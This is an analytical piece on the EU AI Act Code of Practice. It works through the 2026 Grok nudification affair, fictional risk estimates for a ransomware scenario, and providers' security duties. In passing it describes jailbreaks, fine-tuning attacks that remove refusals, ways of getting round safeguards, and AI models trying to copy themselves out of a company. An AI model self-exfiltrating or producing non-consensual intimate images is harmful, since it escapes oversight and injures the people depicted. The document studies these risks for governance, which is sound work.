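### Worked example: non-consensual intimate images

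Non-consensual intimate images are nude or sexual pictures of real people that someone makes or shares without their permission. Appendix 1.1 lists them as an example, but they are not one of the specified risks, so each signatory has to decide whether they are a systemic risk. The Grok affair of 2026 is an unusually good case for working through that decision.

#### What happened

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought the social media platform X in March 2025. Grok has its own website and app, a private chat inside X, and a public X account that people can tag in a post to get a reply (Yaşar, *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, 2026). In July 2025, xAI said it would sign the Code's safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). A month later it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. *AI-generated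 Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that during December, more and more people asked the public account to undress women in photographs. A simple request was enough, without any need to trick the model.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total number of sexualised images at about three million, including some 23,000 of children. The figure for children is rough because the group extrapolated it from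 101 images in a sample of 20,000. The group's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear.

X then restricted image creation on the platform to paying users and, a week later, said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, and some images remained available through direct links after the posts were gone.

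#### Where two careful providers agree

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a top-tier model that can edit photographs. Both have signed the Code and studied the Grok affair, and neither is trying to avoid work. Both include intimate images in their list of candidate risks, because the Code gives them as an example and a similar model has just produced them in huge numbers. They also find much the same sources of risk: the ability to process images, a tendency to comply with harmful requests, a wide release, and many people who want such pictures.

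They then go through the contributing characteristics.

| Characteristic | Evidence from the Grok affair | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | A casual request was enough, but weaker models can also undress people | Disputed |
| Reach-dependent | Output rose 14-fold as attention grew | Yes |
| High velocity | Millions of images appeared before X restricted the feature | Yes |
| Compounding or cascading | The platform spread the images, and the targets included politicians | Possibly |
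| Difficult to reverse | Images stayed online after X had removed the posts | Yes |
| Asymmetric impact | One company's feature made the wave possible, but a great many users took part | Partly |

The evidence on reach needs a caveat because attention was not the only thing that changed. X had also only recently introduced the editing feature. On irreversibility, MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* points out that after one platform removes such material, people can quickly upload it again and spread it to other platforms. The cascading effect is more speculative. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians, in its own sample of 20,000 images, which suggests a possible effect on democratic life but does not demonstrate one.

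A and B agree on all of this. The risk has at least three of the six features, and arguably all of them, but they still have to decide whether it is systemic.

#### Where they part

Company A concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models far from the frontier can already undress people in photographs, and Conger and colleagues report that one forum held 43,000 fake sexual videos in 2023. A also gives its own model and the best free image models the same requests, using photographs of volunteers, and finds the results about equally realistic. If "specific" is read as comparing levels of risk, A's model adds almost none. The head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate also seems to help A's case when he says that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Distribution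 and integration are matters of reach, and a mediocre model on the same platform would have had both.

Company B treats the remaining item, ease of use, as a capability. In B's view, a frontier model understands a casual request, works with almost any photograph and keeps the face recognisable, so people who would never have looked for a specialised tool can make these pictures in seconds. Each picture may look no worse, but harm is much more likely, and the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. B therefore runs a different test, asking ordinary people to produce an altered picture of a volunteer within five minutes. Far more of them succeed with B's model than with the free ones.

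Company A measured how realistic the pictures are, and Company B measured how easily people can make them. Both tests are sensible, and the Code does not prescribe either, so the two companies could reach opposite answers even if their models were identical.

They can also differ over the other essential characteristics. A might say that the images injure dignity and privacy but hardly affect the market, while B reads "Union market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights. On propagation, A might say that the pictures spread between users on social media, not along the value chain. B would reply that every product built on its model inherits the ability to make them, much as Grok's website, app and X account all produced sexual images. The Code's wording favours A on propagation because it requires the impact to spread, but B's reading is at least possible under Article 3(65).

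The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act give B limited support. They describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", which puts less emphasis on capabilities than the article does. But a paraphrase cannot replace the article's wording, and the Commission's later guidelines tie the risks to the most advanced models.

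A has a slightly better case on the text, if its comparison is sound, because the most striking facts of the Grok affair concern reach. But A's comparison should cover more than realism. If ordinary people succeed far more often with its model than with the alternatives, the level of risk is higher, and A should change its answer. Hacker and colleagues would probably agree with A about the law as it stands and with B about what it should be. They regard nudification as proof that models behind the frontier can cause severe harm, and object to a definition that leaves such harm out.

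B must now treat intimate images as a systemic risk and develop scenarios for them. A has no further duty under the Code for this risk until circumstances change. If A later built its model into a social network, that would be a material change, and A would have to repeat the identification.

If a company uses a separate image generator that is below the top tier, the Code does not apply to the generator. But the language model that passes on the user's request may be in the top tier, and access to other AI models is one of the circumstances in Appendix 1.3. The signatory should then examine the two models together.

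#### What the other laws add

A 2026 amendment to the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as reported in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

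The ban does not settle whether the risk is systemic, because it applies to finished AI systems regardless of how advanced their underlying models are. A could say this confirms its view that the problem is not specific to the most advanced models. B could say that legislators would be unlikely to ban something that had no serious effect on the market. Neither argument is decisive. The ban also misses part of the harm. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) noted that the proposals then under discussion would not necessarily cover pictures of women in bikinis, such as many of the Grok images. The final wording, as the Parliament describes it, has the same limit.

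The presumption in recital 118, for models built into platforms that already manage their risks under the Digital Services Act, would not help xAI much. AI Forensics notes that the Digital Services Act does not currently cover Grok's website and app. The presumption also depends on X having managed the risk, and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether it had. The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm.

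The Commission's choice to investigate under the Digital Services Act does not show whether it regards intimate images as a systemic risk under Article 3(65) of the AI Act. It opened the investigation on 26 January 2026, when it could not yet impose penalties on model providers under the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, told Euronews (2026) that Grok was becoming increasingly integrated into X's services, which made X's own duties the obvious place to start.

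### Rules for doubtful cases

Under the Code's recitals, signatories resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by interpreting it in good faith in light of Articles 3(2) and 3(65). For intimate images, the two articles support different answers. Article 3(2) favours B because the harm is severe and, since January 2026, can no longer be called improbable. Article 3(65) favours A because it requires a link to frontier capabilities.

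Good faith still rules out some answers. A signatory could not honestly compare its model only with a five-year-old image generator when assessing what its release adds today, then switch to the best free model for a different risk because that gives a lower figure. Nor could it reject intimate images without testing anything. But A and B are both acting in good faith, so that requirement doesn't settle their disagreement. Reading the Code in light of its objective doesn't help much either, because the objective is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they disagree about whether this risk is systemic.

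The precautionary principle is more useful, because signatories accept it particularly for risks where the data are missing or too poor for a complete assessment. For intimate images, there is plenty of data on the harm but little on how much a frontier model adds to it. A signatory that has not measured this should therefore keep the risk in its assessment. It can leave the risk out if it has measured carefully and found no increase, because precaution addresses a lack of evidence and does not remove a requirement in the Act.

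The commitment to extrapolate current trends might have made a difference to Grok. Requests to undress people rose throughout December 2025, and MediaLaws describes non-consensual pornography as a well-documented and predictable use of generative AI. Any company that projected the December trend forward would have expected a serious problem, though not one that grew 14-fold in nine days.

The AI Office could end the uncertainty by issuing guidance on the Act, which signatories also agree to follow when interpreting the Code. A few paragraphs on intimate images, with a recommended comparison, would give A and B the same test. The chairs of the Code asked for guidance with the opposite emphasis, urging the Commission to announce that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Either kind of guidance would be better than leaving the more cautious of two companies with similar models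 to do more work.

### Who checks the provider's scope

Critics object that a company with an interest in a short list of risks should not draw up that list. Seck and Maier write that providers must consider intimate images but can choose whether to include them. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will pay much attention to risks that enter only through Measure 2.1, because the focus is so clearly on the four specified risks. Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the Act's reliance on codes and standards more broadly, arguing that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

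AI Forensics is more optimistic about the Code, but its argument relies on a mistake. It argues that xAI, by signing, committed itself to identify the risk of intimate images, and it asks the AI Office to investigate on that basis. It places the relevant words in Appendix 1.4, which contains the specified risks, but they are in Appendix 1.1. xAI therefore agreed to draw on the example when compiling candidate risks, not to conclude that the risk is systemic. The AI Office could still ask whether xAI considered the example properly, but that would be a narrower investigation than AI Forensics wants.

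A signatory must account for its decisions, which limits its discretion. Measure 7.3 requires its Model Report to describe how it looked for risks of the five types and what it found. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. Company A would have to be able to produce its comparison of image models. If the comparison were poor, the Office could say that A had not followed the Code, and the duty in Article 55 to assess systemic risks would apply in any case. Seck and Maier describe a provider that is solely responsible and free to do nothing, which is therefore too bleak an account of the law.

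X's experience under the Digital Services Act shows that a company can report on its risks regularly and still miss the main danger. Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X had decided for itself which services belonged in its reports. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission was investigating this question but had not announced a result by early December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

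The Code is stricter than the Digital Services Act in that the AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, or shortly afterwards if the Office allows a delay, and can question the scope at once. It is weaker on publication. X publishes its reports, so an outside researcher could notice what was missing, but a signatory to the Code has to publish only a summary of its Model Report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the assessment results at a high level, but nothing clearly requires it to list the candidates the signatory rejected. The rules for the full report are not much clearer. Measure 7.3 calls for a justification of the systemic risks the signatory identified, plus any information relevant to understanding the results. A good-faith reading would include the reasons for rejecting a serious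 candidate such as intimate images. But a signatory that left them out could say that it had described its process, as the measure requires, and the AI Office would then have to ask for the reasons under Measure 10.1.

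## Estimating severity and deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Once a signatory has identified a risk to assess, it estimates how likely and severe the harm is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code prescribes these steps in some detail, but each signatory chooses the level of risk it will accept and has to justify that choice to the AI Office.

Company C, a fictional signatory, is about to release a model that is good at hacking, so it is assessing the specified risk of cyber offence. All of the company's figures in this example are also fictional.

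### Scenarios and evaluations

Under Measure 2.2, a signatory develops scenarios for each risk, describing how the model could lead to harm. It chooses their number and level of detail, as long as the scenarios are "appropriate". The glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A scenario that said only "criminals misuse the model" would hardly qualify, because nobody could design a test around it.

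Company C writes a more specific scenario, in which a criminal group uses the model to break into a firm that supplies accounting software to thousands of businesses. The group hides ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) in a routine update, which the firm unknowingly sends to its customers.

Company C then collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of similar attacks, and uses it to design its evaluations. Measure 3.2 requires methods that are at least state of the art. These methods can include sets of questions, simulated attacks, red-teaming and "model organisms", models that researchers have given a dangerous trait in order to study it. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can discover abilities nobody thought to look for.

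Under the quality standard in Appendix 3, an evaluation needs internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself), external validity (the test predicts what happens outside it) and reproducibility (other people can get the same result). Tests that simulate hacking tend to be weakest on external validity. In AISI's simulated network attacks, for instance, no defenders responded to the model.

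A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. Signatories must therefore put at least as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as the attackers in their scenarios would. If the criminals in Company C's scenario could retrain the model, write software around it and spend €50,000 on computing, the company's testers have to do the same.

Under the Code, testers need technical skill, knowledge of the field, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. If a company's decision depends on a particular safeguard, such as a filter that blocks hacking requests, the testers must also try to defeat it.

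### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One exception applies if a signatory searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but found no one suitable. The signatory must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

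The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different scenario. This is sensible for a small model derived from a larger one. But any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Small increases in ability could also add up over several releases, because a model that has gone through the assessment can apparently become the reference for the next one.

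In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin count outside evaluation among the Code's strengths but warn of potential loopholes. Both work with ALLAI, an organisation that took part in the drafting. The exceptions to outside evaluation are probably the most obvious loopholes, but the definition of "independent" may matter as much. The glossary requires that an independent evaluator have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. It is unclear how this applies to a small firm that earns most of its income from testing models for a few AI companies.

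The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented the system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The experts' suggestions included criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October but said its views could change, so companies do not yet have a fixed test for evaluators.

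After a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor it and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this access requirement too.

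### Modelling the path to harm

An evaluation measures what a model can do. Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling to get from that to a probability of harm. The signatory works out how the model could cause the harm in its scenarios. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a method that other researchers have used to build nine models of cyber risk. They divide a scenario into steps, estimate how each step would go without AI, use benchmark results to estimate how much AI changes it, and combine the estimates.

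Company C does this for its ransomware scenario. Each probability in the table assumes that the criminals have succeeded at the steps above it.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts the attack within a year | 50% | 50% |
| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 20% | 40% |
| It breaks into the software supplier | 20% | 50% |
| The update spreads widely before anyone stops it | 50% | 50% |
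| The whole attack succeeds | 1% | 5% |

The last row is the product of the others. For severity, Company C assumes that between 2,000 and 10,000 businesses would lose between €500,000 and €1 million each, which gives €1 billion to €10 billion.

The table shows which assumptions the result depends on. For example, if the safeguards failed completely, the chance of a successful attack would rise to between 5% and 12.5%. The table also makes some mistakes easier to spot, such as using the chance that an average criminal breaks into the supplier. Criminals who can get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than most, so Company C must estimate the chance for that kind of group.

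The range of 1% to 5% may be too wide, because it comes from multiplying all the low estimates together and all the high ones together, and Company C is unlikely to have erred in the same direction every time. It may also be too narrow, because it covers only one scenario, and the model could also help someone attack a power company or a bank. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, and that there is little historical data on rare and severe events. Company C's figure of 50% for an attempted attack would probably come from expert opinion, and two panels of experts could easily differ by a factor of two.

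### Writing the estimate in words or numbers

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the estimate in words, numbers or both, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The measure would allow any of the four entries in this table for Company C's risk.

| Format | Company C's risk | What the format hides |
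|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" | Whether the harm is likely, severe or a little of both |
| Matrix in words | Unlikely, high impact | How much probability or damage each word covers |
| Matrix in numbers | 1–5% a year, €1–10 billion | Harm that has no price, and outcomes outside the ranges |
| Probability distribution | Yearly chance of 3% of losing at least €1 billion, 0.5% of at least €10 billion, 0.1% of at least €50 billion | How much of the curve is guesswork |

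"Unlikely" can mean a chance of one in twenty or one in ten thousand. If two companies each report an unlikely risk with a high impact, the AI Office can't tell which of them has the more dangerous model. The companies could easily solve this by publishing the range each word covers, but Measure 3.4 does not require it.

Numerical estimates allow risks to be compared by expected loss, which is probability multiplied by damage, or the average loss per year over a very long period. Company C's lowest figure is 1% of €1 billion, or €10 million a year, and its highest is 5% of €10 billion, or €500 million, which is 50 times as much. The middle value depends on the scale used. The midpoints of the probability and damage ranges, 3% and €5.5 billion, give €165 million. Midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving as equal steps, give about €71 million.

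The distribution contains the most information, especially about extreme outcomes. In Company C's case, it includes a 0.1% chance of losing at least €50 billion, which the matrix leaves out. That possibility alone adds at least €50 million a year to the expected loss, so leaving it out is a substantial error. However, a smooth curve based on a few experts' guesses can look like the result of long observation. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Describing severity in words may be more honest for a harm such as the gradual loss of trust in elections.

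Even with better data, expected loss would not show how quickly damage would happen or whether anyone could undo it. A 1% chance of losing €10 billion and a certain loss of €100 million both have an expected loss of €100 million. Businesses can budget for the certain loss, but a €10 billion attack might never happen, or it might bankrupt hundreds of firms in a week. The Code's contributing characteristics cover speed and reversibility, but only for identifying risks.

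An extreme harm can look minor in a calculation of expected risk because it is improbable. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this a "blind spot" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, and argue that the Act implies judging severity before probability. Most of their evidence, such as the Act's ban on certain practices however rarely they cause harm, concerns AI systems, so it does not transfer directly to general-purpose models. But the definition of risk in Article 3(2) is the same for both, and Article 3(65) also starts with the size of the impact. A signatory that put severity first would require a harm ten times as large to be less than a tenth as likely, but Measures 3.4 and 4.1 do not oblige it to.

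Gasiola and colleagues also show that a probability means little unless the event is specified. If people have a billion conversations a year with Company C's model, the chance that any one of them leads to the ransomware attack is between one in 100 billion and one in 20 billion. Over five years, if nothing changed, the chance of at least one such attack would be between 5% and 23%. These figures all describe the same risk, and the Code does not specify a period. The duty to use state-of-the-art methods and evaluation results should prevent a company from claiming that an attack has zero probability because it has never happened.

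Money is a poor measure of some harms. If the ransomware closed hospitals, patients might die, and Company C would have to put a price on their lives or report the deaths separately. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking the severity of interference with fundamental rights instead of pricing it. The Code lets signatories use several formats side by side, so a signatory could include such a ranking, and probably should for the ransomware scenario.

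### Systemic risk tiers

The signatory then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 bases this decision on measurable systemic risk tiers, at least one of which must lie beyond the model's current abilities. Company C might use these three for cyber offence:

- **Tier 1:** the model helps a person with basic skills to use known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** without human help, the model completes a simulated attack on an undefended company network in at least half of its attempts.
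- **Tier 3:** the model does the same when defenders are actively trying to stop it.

Company C's model has reached tier 2. Its Framework must describe in general terms which safeguards each tier requires. Tier 2 might require filters and monitoring, while tier 3 might require the company to let only security firms it has vetted use the model. Company C must also explain how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable.

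Discrimination, for example, is a risk outside the specified four that calls for criteria other than tiers, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more biased. A signatory could instead limit how often the model's rating of a job application changes when only the applicant's sex is changed. Ziosi and colleagues agree that criteria based on capabilities are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights.

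The drafters weakened the rule on tiers before they finished the Code. An earlier draft required at least one tier at which the company considers the risk unacceptable, so each company would have had to name in advance a capability that it considered too dangerous without safeguards. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) quotes this requirement as if it were still current. A template framework by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, still includes such a tier for cyber offence. A model reaches it when it can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and the risk would then be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Under the final Code, the top tier only has to be one that the model has not reached. When a model reaches it, the company can add a higher tier and continue, as long as it can still justify the risk as acceptable.

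Tiers are based on capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Company C can test whether its model completes a simulated attack, but it cannot test how many criminals will try one next year. Capability is therefore a practical basis for tiers, but it is only loosely linked to the estimate under Measure 3.4. Company C must take its estimate of 1% to 5% into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, yet none of its tiers includes a probability or a sum of money. A tier can also use a measurable score that has no clear link to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, criticised one company for treating a score above 50% on a programming benchmark as a sign of risk without explaining why that score mattered.

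Signatories may add other measures to their tiers, including risk estimates. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks to assess more than what a model can do. It acknowledges that such benchmarks are still in development.

### The safety margin and the overall risk

A signatory must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must account for possible errors and changes in the sources of risk, the assessment itself, and the effectiveness of safeguards.

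For Company C, the sources of risk could change if customers gave the model better hacking tools after its release. The assessment could be wrong because the tests were too short or too few. AISI's two results for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 successes in 10 attempts and later 6 in 10, show how large this uncertainty can be. The first result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two might reflect a real improvement, better testing or chance. Company C's safeguards could also fail, which would raise its highest expected loss from €500 million to €1.25 billion a year.

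Company C could build in a margin by treating tier 3 as reached when the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts instead of 50%. The Code sets no minimum margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' thresholds often include no margin at all. Even a large margin would not help if Company C had overlooked the most dangerous scenario.

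Signatories must find the overall risk acceptable, as well as each individual risk. Suppose Company C estimated a 1% yearly chance of a disaster for each of the four specified risks. If the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be 3.9%, which a company comfortable with 1% might not accept. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies rarely explain how they combine risks, and that it isn't clear how to add up harms as different as cyberattacks and the erosion of trust. They also call it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Measure 4.1 seems to settle this for signatories by requiring each risk to be acceptable. Company C cannot offset a high cyber risk with a low biological one, although risk managers in some other fields accept such trade-offs.

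### When a risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, supply or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before continuing. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify and analyse the risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable.

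Suppose Company C decides that a 1% to 5% yearly chance of a successful attack is too high. It limits the model's hacking abilities to security firms it has vetted, and estimates that criminals would now get past the safeguards in only 2% to 4% of cases. The yearly chance falls to between 0.1% and 0.5%. But almost all of this reduction depends on the vetting, so the company has to test whether attackers can get around it, for example by stealing a vetted firm's account.

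Muller and Teilhard De Chardin object that the Code does not require approval of each model before release and does not address the risks of models that companies use internally. The first objection is correct, since the company makes the decision itself. The second is only partly right, because Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as supply. However, the company does not have to complete the full assessment until it is about to place the model on the market. Before that, lighter tests at intervals it chooses are normally enough, even though the model may have been running inside the company for months.

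### Who should set the acceptable level

Critics say that the Code leaves providers too free to decide how much risk is acceptable. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, whose verdict on the Code is broadly positive, call acceptable systemic risk a new category in the Act that leaves "too much room for interpretation". The category is new for general-purpose models, since Article 55 only requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but Gasiola and colleagues explain that Article 9 already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Unless the EU bans general-purpose models, somebody has to accept some risk, so the main question is who decides how much and by what standard.

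Kyrychenko and colleagues complain more generally that companies get no concrete method for measuring risk. This seems too harsh, since Appendix 3 is quite specific about evaluations and part of their evidence comes from the superseded draft. Their complaint is stronger for the later steps, because the Code does not specify how to turn evaluation results into a probability, how large the safety margin should be, or what level of risk is too high.

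In other industries, authorities set the limits on risk, not the companies that build the aircraft or reactors. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

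The best argument against copying this approach is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough. Aircraft engineers have decades of accident records and can measure how often parts fail. If the AI Office set a limit of €100 million in expected losses a year, the limit would fall within Company C's estimate of €10 million to €500 million. The Office could require the upper end of the range to stay below the limit, but companies would then have a reason to produce lower and narrower estimates, as they would if Article 3(65) contained a number. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and expect it when providers choose the method themselves. A limit would therefore achieve little without common rules for estimating risk.

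Letting providers justify their own levels also has advantages. They know their models and safeguards better than anyone else, and a limit that suits cyberattacks might be useless for manipulation. Providers must write down their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to lower the standard once they have seen the test results and want to release the model. If a provider changes a tier, it must record how and why.

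This argument assumes that a company has some standard to justify. A company could describe its tiers and safeguards in detail without stating how likely a catastrophe it is prepared to accept, which would leave the AI Office with little to judge the justification against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for a stated maximum level of risk in terms of probability and severity. It also found no sign in one company's framework that the company had consulted the public or regulators about that level. The Code requires a Framework to describe whether governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions, but it allows the answer to be "no". Following the format isn't enough either. In the November 2025 version of its own template, METR (2025) warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

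Relative standards don't need a fixed limit, but they again raise the problem of choosing a baseline. European transport regulators use a common baseline, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. AI companies each choose their own, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed.

Another possible standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* applies to the Act. A company would then have to keep adding safeguards until the cost of another was unreasonable for its benefit. Vetting cuts the chance of an attack by a factor of ten, so Company C would probably have to introduce it unless the cost were enormous. Under the Code, by contrast, if Company C finds a 1% to 5% chance of an attack acceptable from the start, Commitment 4 does not require it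 to reduce the risk further.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These thresholds determine which harms count, but not how probable such a harm may be before a developer has to stop, so adopting them in the EU would solve only half of the problem.

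The critics are right that there is too little guidance on the acceptable level of risk, but a binding limit would be premature. Alongside an indicative scale of harm, the AI Office could set a common period for estimates, such as a year, and a probability range for words such as "unlikely". It could also ask each signatory to state the highest probability it would accept at each level of severity. Company C would then have to write, for example, that it accepts a 1% yearly chance of an attack causing €10 billion in damage, and the Office could ask it to explain that choice.

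## The duties that follow from the assessment

A signatory that finds a risk acceptable usually does so because it assumes its safeguards work. Suppose Company C, the fictional provider in the ransomware example, accepts the remaining cyber risk because it gives its model's full hacking abilities only to security firms it has vetted. It then has to keep the vetting effective, protect the model from theft, explain its decisions to the AI Office and assign staff responsibility for these tasks. The Code sets most of the types of duty and their deadlines, but the amount of work depends largely on the signatory's own assessment.

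### Safeguards that hold up under attack

Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code's examples of such pressure are jailbreaking (wording requests so that a model ignores its rules) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model, for instance to remove its refusals). Its examples of mitigations, all optional, include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring requests and answers, and releasing the model in stages.

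Whether a mitigation is "sufficiently" robust depends on the level of risk the signatory accepted. Company C assumed that criminals would get past its vetting in 2% to 4% of cases. If its testers got past in 20% of cases, the vetting would be too weak, even if no competitor had anything better. But if Company C had accepted its original estimate of a 1% to 5% yearly chance of an attack, a 20% failure rate would have been good enough, because that estimate already assumed failure rates of 20% to 40%. A signatory that accepts more risk therefore also has a weaker duty to mitigate it.

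If Company C let anyone download the model's parameters, criminals could run it without the filters or the vetting and retrain it until it stopped refusing. Of the safeguards above, only filtering the training data would still offer much protection. Company C would have to show that this filtering was enough, release a weaker version or keep the parameters private.

Vetting also creates a risk, because vetted firms get a more dangerous product than everyone else. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary public access and have covered such "trusted access" programmes less consistently. The paper is about biology, but the same gap could easily occur with hacking. Company C should test the version that vetted firms use, and watch for a firm that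 suddenly behaves like an attacker.

### Security against thieves and insiders

Someone who steals the parameters has the model without its safeguards, so Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect them. A signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must include two groups:

- **Outside attackers who do not work for a state.** The glossary describes an operation comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
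- **Insiders.** These include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies, and also AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. The Code covers accidental leaks under the same heading.

The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do. This part of the duty grows most as models become more capable. A foreign intelligence service can spend far more than €1 million, but the Code does not name states. Company C has to decide for itself whether any government would want a model that is good at hacking, and it would be hard to argue in good faith that none would.

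Appendix 4 lists security objectives and a way to achieve each one. For example, a signatory must keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased parameters, encrypt them, check the backgrounds of staff with access to them, and run models in isolated environments so that the models cannot copy themselves elsewhere. The signatory can replace a listed method with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. It can also introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable.

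A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. However, Commitment 6 also covers sabotage, and tampering with a mediocre model could still harm millions of users. It is also unclear how to compare two models when one is better overall and the other is better at hacking. If Company C's model trailed Kimi K3 in general ability but beat it at hacking, stealing it would still be worthwhile, so the exemption should not apply.

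Article 55(1) requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk and contains no such exemption. A signatory could reply that its cybersecurity is adequate because it follows the Code, which the Commission has assessed favourably. This defence is reasonable against a charge of failing to prevent theft, but weaker if the company took no precautions against sabotage. In practice, a company that is also developing a stronger model will probably maintain its security measures, because both models are likely to run on the same infrastructure.

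### The Framework

The Framework covers the company's whole approach to systemic risk, so one document can serve all its models. Besides the tiers and the safeguards for each tier, it explains when the company will run lighter tests during development, who is responsible for what, and how the company will update the document.

The signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for the systemic-risk tier, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the Framework, the signatory must assess whether it is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must include any breaches, such as skipping a test to meet a launch date, and the reasons for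 them.

The Framework describes each tier's safeguards only in general terms, but GovAI recommends that companies link each capability threshold to a specific response. If Company C promised only "enhanced monitoring", it could decide later what that meant, but the AI Office can check a promise of "access for vetted firms only".

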